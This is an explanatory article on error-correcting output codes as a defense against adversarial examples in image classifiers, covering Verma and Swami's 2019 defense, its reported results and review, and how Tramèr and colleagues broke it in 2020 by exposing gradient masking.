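# Error-correcting output codes as a defense against adversarial examples, and how the defense was broken

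## Output codes and adversarial examples before 2019

An error-correcting output code (ECOC) assigns each class in a classification problem a string of bits, called its codeword. The designer chooses the codewords so that any two differ in many positions, which lets a classifier get some bits wrong and still arrive at the right class. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Verma and Swami proposed output codes as a defense in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke that defense, along with twelve others, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Output codes are much older than research on adversarial examples, and their inventors did not design them to resist attacks.

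### Error-correcting output codes

Most classifiers use a one-hot code. With ten classes, there are ten outputs, and each class's label has a single 1 and nine 0s. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) compared this with a table that has one column per bit and one row per class, where each row is that class's codeword. For each column, a learning algorithm trains a binary classifier (in a neural network, one output unit) to tell the classes marked 1 from the classes marked 0. To classify a new example, the system runs all the binary classifiers, collects their bits into a string, and picks the class whose codeword differs from that string in the fewest positions (the smallest Hamming distance).

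Their recipe for four classes gives codewords of seven bits. Here it is with the names of four kinds of picture attached to the rows, and with the distance from each codeword to the string 0011101:

| Class | Codeword | Distance from 0011101 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1111111 | 3 |
| dog | 0000111 | 3 |
| ship | 0011001 | 1 |
| truck | 0101010 | 5 |

The first column picks out cats, and the fifth happens to separate the animals from the vehicles. Suppose the picture shows a ship and the fifth classifier classifies it as an animal. The output is then 0011101 instead of 0011001. The codeword for ship is still the nearest, so the answer is right despite the wrong bit.

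The number of wrong bits a code can correct depends on its minimum Hamming distance *d*, the distance between its two closest codewords. If *e* bits are wrong, the output is *e* steps from the true codeword and at least *d* − *e* steps from any other. The true codeword is therefore certain to be the nearest if *e* < *d* − *e*, so the code can correct up to ⌊(*d* − 1)/2⌋ errors. All pairs of codewords in the table above are four steps apart, so that code corrects one error. If the sixth bit is wrong as well, the output is 0011111, which is two steps from each of ship, cat and dog. A one-hot code has *d* = 2 and corrects no errors. Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code for the ten digits has *d* = 7 and corrects three.

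This is why the codewords must be far apart. Earlier researchers had often given each bit a meaning, such as "contains a vertical line" for handwritten digits, and these codes tend to have poor separation. In one six-bit example, the codewords for 4 and 5 differ in only one bit.

The columns must also be far apart. If two columns are identical, the algorithm learns the same task twice and makes the same mistakes twice. The same happens if one column is the exact opposite of the other, since most algorithms treat 0 and 1 alike. Suppose each of 15 binary classifiers is wrong on one input in ten. If their errors are independent, three or fewer are wrong about 94% of the time, and the code corrects all of those cases. If they all fail on the same inputs, the system is right 90% of the time, the same as a single classifier. Columns are harder to keep apart when there are few classes, because *k*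 classes allow only 2^(*k*−1) − 1 distinct, useful columns. Three classes allow only three, which form the one-hot code.

Dietterich and Bakiri found that, with decision trees, error-correcting output codes beat the ordinary multiclass method by a statistically significant margin on six of eight datasets. With neural networks, the codes beat the one-hot code on four of five datasets, significantly on three. On NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English text letter by letter, trees with output codes got 74.3% of letters right, against 70.0% for ordinary trees and 68.6% for one-hot trees. Changing which class got which codeword made little difference. Output codes made the trees much larger, with 332,383 leaves in total on a letter-recognition task, compared with 2,353 for the ordinary tree.

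The codes also gave usable estimates of confidence. Each binary classifier can output a probability instead of a bit, and the system then adds up how far those probabilities are from each codeword. The answer is more trustworthy when the nearest codeword is much closer than the second nearest. Dietterich and Bakiri tested this by discarding the least confident answers and measuring accuracy on the rest. On NETtalk, the coded trees were more accurate than the other methods no matter how many answers were discarded. With networks, accuracy for a 61-bit code rose steadily to 100% as more answers were discarded, but accuracy for a very long 159-bit code fell when only the most confident answers were kept. Dietterich and Bakiri could not explain the difference.

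Dietterich and Bakiri also could not explain why the method worked. A code cannot correct errors that coincide, but in practice the binary classifiers' errors were fairly independent, although one would expect classifiers trained with the same algorithm on the same data to make errors together. The two called explaining this independence the key open problem.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

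Research on defenses has to specify what the attacker may know and do. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defense. The perturbation limit, ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A common choice for small color photographs is 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more inputs.

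The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after *t* steps and y is its true class. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and the attack moves the pixel by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then limits each pixel's total change from the original to at most ε. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability the network assigns to the true class falls. The network computes these probabilities by applying the softmax function to its raw outputs, called logits.

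*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, instead of maximizing the loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size. The attack balances the size of the perturbation against a margin loss, which in its simplest form is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit.

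Adversarial training is a defense that uses PGD to perturb each batch of training images, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the perturbed versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with ε at 8/255. The same kind of network without adversarial training reached 95.2% on clean images. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that a network's gradients guide an attack toward higher loss, but many defenses of the time produced networks without such gradients.

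### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A model masks its gradients when an attacker cannot use them to find adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also showed how an attacker can get around masking by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting images against the real target.

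Defensive distillation, an early defense that Swami co-invented, trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, typically 100, and removes the division afterwards. It seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that training made the logits about a hundred times larger, which offset the division. Once the division was removed, softmax gave nearly all the probability to one class, and the gradient became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero. The attacks that preceded PGD therefore had no gradient to use, but an attack on the logits themselves succeeded on every image.

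Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Some defenses had shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because an operation has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Others used randomness at test time, which made any single gradient misleading, or ran computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. The claims for adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, held up.

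One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which blocked gradients. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by computing the model's output with the true encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The original evaluation had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial examples made on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker without access to the defended model had therefore done better than one with full access.

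They concluded that every proposed defense must be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is fully specified, with full knowledge of it, and is bound only by the stated limits on the attacker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers included such a test in 2017, and about a third did in 2018.

In February 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected advice on how to run these tests. Much of it concerns signs that an attack is malfunctioning and that the measured robustness is therefore too high:

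- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that ignores gradients, or one carried over from another model, does better than a white-box attack with gradients.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, so the attack had not finished.
- A larger perturbation limit does not make the attack more successful.
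- Accuracy stays above chance when the perturbation limit is very large.

The last check is the hardest to dispute because it doesn't depend on how the defense works. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can move every pixel to the middle of the scale and turn any picture into the same gray square. The classifier must give the same answer for all of them, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. If an attack at that limit leaves accuracy at 40%, it failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and it probably missed some at smaller limits too. Mądry and colleagues had made the same objection in 2017 to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. However, passing all the checks proves little. Carlini and colleagues thought it likely that some completely ineffective defenses would pass every one.

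### Random noise and chosen errors

Dietterich and Bakiri had described learning as a communication problem, in which the identity of the class is sent over a noisy channel consisting of the input features, the training data and the learning algorithm. Verma and Swami treated the adversarial perturbation as the noise. They acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial perturbations, unlike the noise in coding theory, are not random.

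Coding theory offers some protection against errors chosen by an adversary. *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010) contrasts Claude Shannon's model of a channel, in which errors follow a known probability law, with Richard Hamming's, in which an adversary chooses the errors, up to a maximum number. The bound of ⌊(*d* − 1)/2⌋ correctable errors belongs with Hamming's model because it holds whichever bits are wrong. It still requires a limit on the number of wrong bits, but an attacker on an image classifier is limited in how much each pixel can change. Nothing in the code turns a limit of 0.031 per pixel into a limit on the number of wrong bits.

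Once the number of wrong bits exceeds the cap, the result depends heavily on whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker. There are 35 ways to flip three of the seven bits in the codeword for ship. Twelve of them decode to a wrong class, 22 produce a tie, and one decodes to ship. Random noise may cause any of the 35, but an attacker who can control the bits will flip the third, fourth and fifth, which gives 0000101, one bit away from the codeword for dog.

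The output bits are easier to steer than the channel analogy suggests, because every bit is a function of the same image. A perturbation that makes a ship look more like a dog to one binary classifier may do so to several others. Verma and Swami noted that such correlated errors reduce the effective Hamming distance between codewords. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), independent work from the same year, gave column separation a new purpose, which was to make the binary tasks different enough that an adversarial example for one classifier should not work on the rest. This addresses errors that spread from one bit to another by accident, but a white-box attacker can target all the bits together by following the gradient of a loss that covers them.

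## The 2019 defense and its reported results

Verma and Swami changed an ordinary image classifier in three ways. They replaced softmax with a decoder that compares the network's outputs with each class's codeword, replaced the one-hot code with a Hadamard code, and divided the output bits among four separate networks. They did not use adversarial training. They considered the robustness a by-product of encoding the labels properly, and they expected the method to strengthen any other defense.

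### Decoding by correlation

Softmax gives class *k* the probability exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), where *z* is the list of logits. Exponentials grow so quickly that two classes get similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal, and for almost any combination of logits, one class gets nearly all the probability. Verma and Swami called this a fatal flaw because an attacker who changes the answer will usually produce a confident wrong answer.

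Their decoder passes each logit through an S-shaped function σ, which squashes it into a fixed range, and then computes

p(k) = max(σ(z) · Cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(σ(z) · Cᵢ, 0)

Here Cₖ is the codeword for class *k*. The dot product of the squashed outputs and the codeword is large when the two match. For codewords of 0s and 1s, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which ranges from 0 to 1. For codewords of +1s and −1s, σ is tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. The max then sets negative scores to zero, because a probability cannot be negative.

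Suppose there are two classes with the one-hot codewords (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the logits for an image of the first class are 6 and −6. The table shows the probability of the second, wrong class as an attacker changes the logits:

| Logits | Softmax | Logistic decoder |
|---|---|---|
| (6, −6) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (6, 10) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (−6, 10) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the first logit is 6, raising the second to 10 is enough to get a confident wrong answer from softmax. The new decoder uses the logistic function, which turns both 6 and 10 into numbers close to 1, so it splits the probability almost evenly. To get a confident wrong answer from this decoder, the attacker must also lower the first logit.

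However, the predicted class changes in the second row under both decoders. The logistic decoder gives the wrong class 0.5006 and the right one 0.4994. The logistic function always increases, so with a one-hot code both decoders predict the class with the largest logit and differ only in their confidence. The reported results fit this. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 7.0% with softmax and 6.0% with the logistic decoder. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 8.2% and 9.3%, respectively.

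A NeurIPS reviewer of Verma and Swami's paper also disputed the argument about confidence. The reviewer asked why the volume of the uncertain region should matter, since a network does not produce all logits equally often. Its answers will be overconfident if its logits are usually far apart and underconfident if they are usually close together, and the shape of softmax does not determine which happens.

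### Hadamard codewords

With a one-hot code, an attacker can cause an error by changing a single logit. To make the attacker change many, Verma and Swami took their codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows have a dot product of zero. Two rows of length *N* that differ in *d* positions have a dot product of *N* − 2*d*, so any two rows of a Hadamard matrix differ in exactly half their positions. By the same formula, when every output is exactly +1 or −1, the class with the highest correlation also has the nearest codeword, so the decoder is equivalent to Dietterich and Bakiri's.

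No code for ten classes can do better with 16 bits. Plotkin's bound says that the minimum distance of a code with *M* codewords of *N* bits is at most

d ≤ ⌊ (N/2) · M/(M − 1) ⌋

The proof works by counting the pairs of classes that each column separates. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and a column can separate at most 25 of them, by putting five classes on each side. Sixteen columns therefore produce at most 400 differences, or 8.9 per pair on average, and the closest pair cannot be further apart than the average. Distances are whole numbers, so the minimum distance is at most 8, which the Hadamard code achieves. The bound is 17 with 32 bits and 35 with 64 bits, while the Hadamard code's minimum distances are 16 and 32.

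To see what a distance of 8 means for an attacker, suppose the network outputs the true class's 16-bit codeword exactly. The true class scores 16 and every other class scores 0. The attacker picks a rival class and flips bits in the eight positions where the two codewords differ. (Flipping any other bit lowers both scores equally.) Each flip takes 2 from the true class and gives 2 to the rival:

| Bits flipped | True class | Rival |
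|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 |

Counting only complete flips, the attacker needs five to change the answer, compared with one changed logit under the one-hot code. But tanh outputs can take any value between −1 and 1, so four complete flips and a slight weakening of a fifth output are enough. Pushing all eight outputs just past zero also works. The code is therefore less of an obstacle to a perturbation that changes many outputs slightly.

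Verma and Swami also had another reason for choosing orthogonal codewords, which was to make the decoder give a class a probability of 1 whenever the network outputs that class's codeword exactly. If another class's codeword were positively correlated with it, the decoder would assign some of the probability to that other class. With orthogonal codewords, every other class scores zero. Negative correlations would also work, since the decoder sets them to zero.

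None of this limits how many outputs a small change to the image can affect. To connect the two, Verma and Swami used the Jacobian *J*, the table of slopes that describes how each logit responds to each pixel. For a small change δx to the image, the logits change by about *J*δx, so

‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

If ‖J‖ is similar for both kinds of network, and an attacker must change the logits more to reach another class of the Hadamard code, then the attacker must also change the image more. The defense's designers wrote that they had found similar values of ‖J‖ on several datasets. But the inequality uses the slopes at the original image, and those slopes may change within the perturbation limit. A reviewer asked whether the code and a bound on the network's slopes could together guarantee robustness. The published paper gives no such guarantee and leaves combining the method with provable defenses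 to future work.

#### Columns of the code

The Hadamard code is less impressive when judged by its columns. For CIFAR-10, Verma and Swami described taking the first ten rows of a 16-row Hadamard matrix, and they left a closer look at the columns to future work. In the standard construction, named after the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester, four copies of a smaller matrix form one twice as large, with the signs reversed in the bottom right copy:

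H₁₆ = [ H₈ H₈ ; H₈ −H₈ ]

The first column is then +1 for all ten classes, so that bit carries no information about the class. The first eight codewords are eight-bit strings written twice, so each column in the left half matches its counterpart in the right half on those eight of the ten classes. Any two codewords still differ in eight positions, but some of those positions define nearly the same task, so errors in them are likely to coincide.

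Nair (2023), in *Error Correcting Output codes*, a notebook about the method, changed five of the constant column's entries to −1 and shuffled the rows before selecting ten. The resulting code has no constant column, and its minimum distance is still 8, but the fourth and sixth columns differ on only two classes, and the third and thirteenth agree on only two. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, randomly generated a slightly better 16-bit code with the same minimum distance, in which every pair of columns differs on at least three classes and agrees on at least three.

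### Four separate networks

The last change was meant to reduce errors that occur together, which Verma and Swami argued common attacks exploit. The loss usually rises fastest in directions that affect several correlated logits at once, and gradient attacks follow those directions. Verma and Swami therefore trained four networks with no shared parameters, each of which output a quarter of the bits. In an ordinary ensemble, every network learns the same task, so designers often have to force the networks to differ, for example by training each on a different part of the input. Verma and Swami thought their networks would differ enough without such measures because the columns of the code already gave them different tasks.

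The bits are only partly separate, however. As Philippon and Gagné pointed out, the binary classifiers within each network share the layers that extract features from the image. Panousis, Alexos and colleagues, in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, based their own networks on the 2019 code and listed the layers. An image first passes through nine convolutional layers, and the network then splits into a small branch for each bit. On CIFAR-10, the shared layers have 500,864 parameters and each branch has 19,625, which matches the total that Verma and Swami reported for the 16-bit ensemble:

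4 × 500,864 + 16 × 19,625 = 2,317,456

Each network's four bits therefore share about 86% of its parameters. The 64-bit ensemble also has four networks, so sixteen bits depend on each set of shared layers. In the example above, the attacker must affect at least two networks to cause five flips, but not five independent classifiers. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020), Zhang, Tondi and colleagues used a separate network for every bit because Verma and Swami had suggested that more networks would increase robustness.

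According to Panousis and colleagues, Verma and Swami added random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.032 on CIFAR-10. These values are almost the same as the perturbation limits in the tests, but random noise is much easier to resist than a perturbation chosen by an attacker. Even the softmax network classified 81.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when Verma and Swami changed each pixel at random by up to 0.1, three times the attacker's limit.

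### Results under attack

Verma and Swami tested the models in the white-box setting with several existing attacks. Apart from PGD, these included the Carlini-Wagner attack and the Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), which they chose because it was at or near the top of public rankings in mid-2019. They compared their models with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The results on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 for PGD, were as follows:

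| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8% | not tested |
| One-hot, logistic decoder | 86.5% | 6.0% | 14% | not tested |
| 16-bit Hadamard, one network | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8% | not tested |
| One-hot, logistic decoder, two networks | 87.7% | 10.0% | 24% | not tested |
| 16-bit Hadamard, four networks | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76% | 51.4% |
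| 32-bit Hadamard, four networks | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78% | 53.9% |
| 64-bit Hadamard, four networks | 89.6% | 60.1% | 76% | 54.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8% | 44.7% |

If these figures were right, the defense beat adversarial training under every attack in the table and was more accurate on clean images. The 16-bit ensemble also had about a twentieth as many parameters as the adversarially trained network, and it was much faster to train because it didn't require generating adversarial examples.

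The jump from about 10% to 51.5% is hard to explain from the table. The Hadamard code alone added 2.9 percentage points to the softmax network's robust accuracy, and dividing one-hot outputs between two networks added about as much. Combining a Hadamard code with an ensemble added 44.5 points. Verma and Swami attributed this gain to a larger Hamming distance combined with less correlated bits. That is possible, but the comparison does not isolate the two causes. The one-hot ensemble had two networks instead of four and used the logistic function instead of tanh, and there was no one-hot ensemble of four networks.

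Lengthening the codes from 16 to 64 bits raised accuracy by 8.6 points under PGD but by only 2.9 points under DAA. The 64-bit ensemble was also 5.8 points less accurate under DAA than under PGD, so at least some of the apparent benefit of longer codes came from PGD's weakness against them.

On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the 16-bit ensemble reached 92.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 92.5% for the adversarially trained network. On clean images, the two scored 99.5% and 98.5% respectively. The 32-bit ensemble reached 89.8% under PGD. Both ensembles scored 100% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is strange for an attack with no fixed perturbation limit, because a large enough change can turn any digit into another.

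### Confidence on adversarial images

Verma and Swami also claimed that their ensembles often gave adversarial examples a low probability, so that a user could tell when not to trust an answer. They plotted the probability of the predicted class for 2,000 MNIST test images. On clean images it was nearly always high. On adversarial images, the ensembles' probabilities formed a low group and a high group. Images in the low group tended to resemble no digit, while those in the high group tended to look like the digit the model had predicted. Verma and Swami regarded the mistakes in the high group as reasonable.

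The ensembles also rarely made confident predictions on images of random noise, which have no correct label. On CIFAR-10, the 16-bit ensemble gave its predicted class a probability below 0.9 on 99.9% of these images, compared with 98.1% for the adversarially trained network and 40.4% for the softmax network. On MNIST, the figures were 98.8% for the ensemble and 35.1% for the adversarially trained network.

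Much of this follows from how the decoder computes probabilities. Suppose one bit of a 16-bit codeword is wrong, in a column that has five classes on each side. The true class's score falls from 16 to 14, and the scores of the five classes on the other side each rise from 0 to 2. The true class's probability is now 14/24, or 0.58, even though the prediction is not close to changing. The decoder therefore assigns low confidence whenever the outputs fall between codewords.

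An attacker can raise the confidence of an adversarial example by making more flips. With exactly five flips in the earlier example, the rival's probability is at most 10/16, or 0.63, but with all eight flips it is 1. Low confidence on adversarial examples from one attack therefore doesn't show that confident ones are hard to find. Verma and Swami acknowledged that they had not carefully studied whether their probabilities were well calibrated, meaning whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

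### Review at NeurIPS

Verma and Swami's NeurIPS submission had no results on CIFAR-10. Two of the three reviewers asked for them, and one of the two also asked for stronger attacks than PGD, which appeared to have run for 100 steps in the draft. Verma and Swami supplied both in their reply. The two reviewers raised their scores, and one described the defense's ten-point lead over adversarial training under the DAA attack as a big improvement.

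The remaining reviewer was more skeptical of the theory, describing one code in the draft as a repetition code, which repeats the same bits, and asking why it should help. Repetition increases the distance between codewords, but it also makes the final layer respond more strongly to its inputs, which could cancel the benefit. The reviewer added that adversarial examples exist even with only two classes, where there are no interesting codes.

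The meta-reviewer, who summarized the reasons for the decision, agreed with the other two reviewers. He or she credited Verma and Swami with showing that a well-known idea could be used for adversarial robustness, and called the results "very promising", especially those on CIFAR-10. The only correction requested was to credit the distance bound to Plotkin, since the draft had presented an equivalent result as a new theorem. No reviewer asked for an attack designed for the new decoder.

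### The argument against gradient masking

Verma and Swami knew that many earlier defenses had only masked their gradients. One reason they gave for thinking that theirs did not was that it used ordinary convolutional and fully connected layers and changed only how the output was encoded. It had no random steps or non-differentiable operations, unlike several of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues had broken.

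Verma and Swami also ran a test recommended by Carlini and colleagues, plotting accuracy under PGD on 200 test images at increasing perturbation limits. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply around ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image gray, and approached zero at larger limits. They called this crucial evidence of genuine robustness. The ensembles also remained more accurate than the adversarially trained networks at limits above those used to train those networks, which Verma and Swami took as a sign that the ensembles' robustness did not depend on a particular limit.

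Passing this test does not show that the same attack finds the adversarial examples at ε = 0.031, and the attacks published in 2020 found far more of them.

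## The 2020 attacks on the defense

Verma and Swami had offered their curve of accuracy against perturbation limit as evidence that the defense did not mask its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same curve that it did, because accuracy on MNIST under PGD was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which no classifier can achieve. They traced the masking to the way the code computed the loss, built an attack that avoided it, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to under 5%. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues attacked output-code networks that they had built themselves and also found them easy to fool.

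### An impossible accuracy

Verma and Swami had mentioned the gray square only to explain why accuracy dropped around ε = 0.5. But at that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same square, so robust accuracy on MNIST cannot exceed about 10%. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, stressed that this holds for any model, defense or training method. He was writing about a newer defense whose designers claimed over 60% accuracy at the same limit, in a paper accepted by a leading security conference.

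The classifier had an accuracy of nearly 40% after PGD, so it was still right on nearly 80 of the 200 test images. The gray square would have left it right on only about 20. PGD therefore failed on almost 60 images for which an attacker can find adversarial examples without computing any gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues applied a stricter standard and wrote that accuracy should have reached 0% at ε = 0.5. The gray square alone doesn't prove that accuracy should be 0%, since it leaves one class correct, but 40% is too high by either standard.

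This showed that PGD was malfunctioning on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 curve stopped at ε = 0.3, so it did not show how far off those results were, and Tramèr and colleagues read the code to find out.

### How the gradient disappeared

The code computed the attack's loss in four steps:

1. An S-shaped function squashes each logit into a fixed range.
2. The code takes a logarithm as it merges the outputs into class scores.
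3. Softmax turns the results into probabilities.
4. The cross-entropy loss takes the logarithm of the true class's probability.

On paper, the second and third steps are harmless. Softmax starts by exponentiating its inputs, which undoes the logarithm. For class scores *s*,

softmax(log s)ₖ = sₖ / Σᵢ sᵢ

which is the division in Verma and Swami's decoder. Tramèr and colleagues likened this processing to computing log(exp(y)), which just returns y. But a computer rounds the result of every step, and they called this particular chain "exceptionally numerically unstable".

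The squashing function shows how rounding can destroy a gradient. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. Anything much closer to 1 than that becomes exactly 1. Software typically computes the slope of tanh from its output, as 1 − tanh²(z), so the slope then becomes exactly 0:

| Logit | tanh | True slope | Slope in 32-bit arithmetic |
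|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.99991 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| 8 | 0.9999998 | 0.00000045 | 0.00000048 |
| 10 | 0.999999996 | 0.000000008 | 0 |

The logistic function reaches exactly 1 at a logit of about 16.6, with the same result.

To get the gradient for a pixel, the software multiplies the slopes of all the steps along each path from the pixel to the loss, so a single zero slope makes that path contribute nothing. A tiny slope would not hinder PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign and changes a pixel as much for a gradient of 0.000000008 as for 8. But if the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. If only some of the outputs are saturated, PGD still changes the image, but the gradient gives no information about how to flip the saturated bits. This is a serious handicap because an attacker has to change several bits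 to defeat this defense.

Even without rounding, the decoder has a flat region because it sets negative class scores to zero. If only the true class has a positive score *s*, its probability is *s*/*s* = 1 for any *s*, so small changes to the image do not affect the loss.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the chain of operations was the cause. Their evidence is that the attack worked far better after they removed the steps they suspected, but they did not measure how much each step contributed.

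### The repaired attack

The 2020 attacks removed the squashing function, tanh, and the logarithm from the merging step, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. Suppose a network has 16 logits, each equal to 10 or −10, with signs that match the true class's codeword, and every rival's codeword differs from that one in eight positions. With tanh, all 16 slopes round to zero. Without it, the true class scores 16 × 10 = 160 and every rival scores 0, so the margin loss is 0 − 160 = −160. Moving any of the eight differing logits one unit toward a rival lowers the true class's score by 1 and raises the rival's by 1, so the loss rises by 2. That slope is the same for a logit of 10 as for one of 1,000.

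Carlini and Wagner had already measured how an attack's success depends on whether it computes its loss from probabilities or logits. They tried the same margin formula with each on an undefended MNIST network, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded on every image with logits, but on 44% to 74% of images with probabilities, depending on how they kept the pixels within the valid range.

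The simplified function is only a stand-in for the defense, so an image counts as an adversarial example only if the complete defense misclassifies it. In the example above, changing one logit from 10 to −100 gives the rival class a score of 110 and the true class 50 under the simplified function. But the complete defense applies tanh, which reduces the change to one flipped bit, and the true class still wins by 14 to 2.

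This first version of the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 20% at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues then added three common refinements:

- They ran a separate attack toward each of the nine wrong classes. An untargeted attack pushes toward whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and that class may change from one step to the next.
- They repeated each of the nine attacks five times from different random starting points.
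- They accepted an adversarial example from any of PGD's 100 steps, instead of checking only the last one.

The last refinement is fair because every intermediate image is within the perturbation limit, and a white-box attacker can check each one. Together, the refinements give the attacker up to 9 × 5 × 100 = 4,500 candidate images for each original. Accuracy fell below 5%. Tramèr and colleagues did not report the effect of each refinement separately, but they said such tricks are typically worth a few percentage points each.

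The undefended softmax network had scored 7.0% under Verma and Swami's own PGD at the same limit. The two figures come from different attacks, and the stronger attack would probably have lowered the 7.0% as well, so they don't show that the defense made the network weaker. But the new result removes the evidence for a gain of about 50 points and reverses the comparison with adversarial training, which had scored 47.0%.

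The warning sign came from the MNIST results, so the reported 92.9% accuracy at ε = 0.3 is doubtful, but Tramèr and colleagues did not give a new figure.

Tramèr and colleagues' description of the defense also differs from the original. They described codewords of 0s and 1s with sigmoid outputs, while the best-performing ensembles used +1s and −1s with tanh. They described each bit as coming from an independently trained classifier, while the original divided the bits among four networks. Their formula for the prediction picks the class whose codeword is *furthest* from the output, because it uses "arg max" where it should use "arg min". These slips would matter to someone rebuilding the defense from their description, but they matter less for the measured accuracy, because Tramèr and colleagues worked from the defense's source code.

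### White-box but not adaptive

In the conference version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues write that Verma and Swami's paper "does not contain an adaptive evaluation". Verma and Swami had tested the defense in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows how the defense works, but an attack is adaptive only if the attacker uses that knowledge to redesign the attack.

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask for attacks that have access to the full defense from end to end and use a loss function changed as needed to cause misclassification. Verma and Swami met the first requirement but not the second. They described their attack procedures as standard, and they chose the DAA attack for its position in public rankings, which measured success against the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues had warned that even the best existing attacks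 may fail on a new defense, because those attacks were developed and tested on older ones.

Using several attacks did not make up for this. PGD, DAA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a fourth attack that Verma and Swami ran, which rescales the image before applying the Carlini-Wagner method, all rely on gradients, so a fault in the gradients could weaken all four. Carlini and colleagues had recommended adding an attack that does not use gradients and one that transfers adversarial examples from a similar model, but Verma and Swami's tables of results include neither.

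This omission was unusual among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The designers of almost all the others had attempted an adaptive attack, though they often reused one that had worked on an earlier defense and didn't fit it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues took defenses from three leading conferences, choosing each one to illustrate a different idea. They included this one because another defense based on several networks had already failed, and they wanted to see whether this one would do better.

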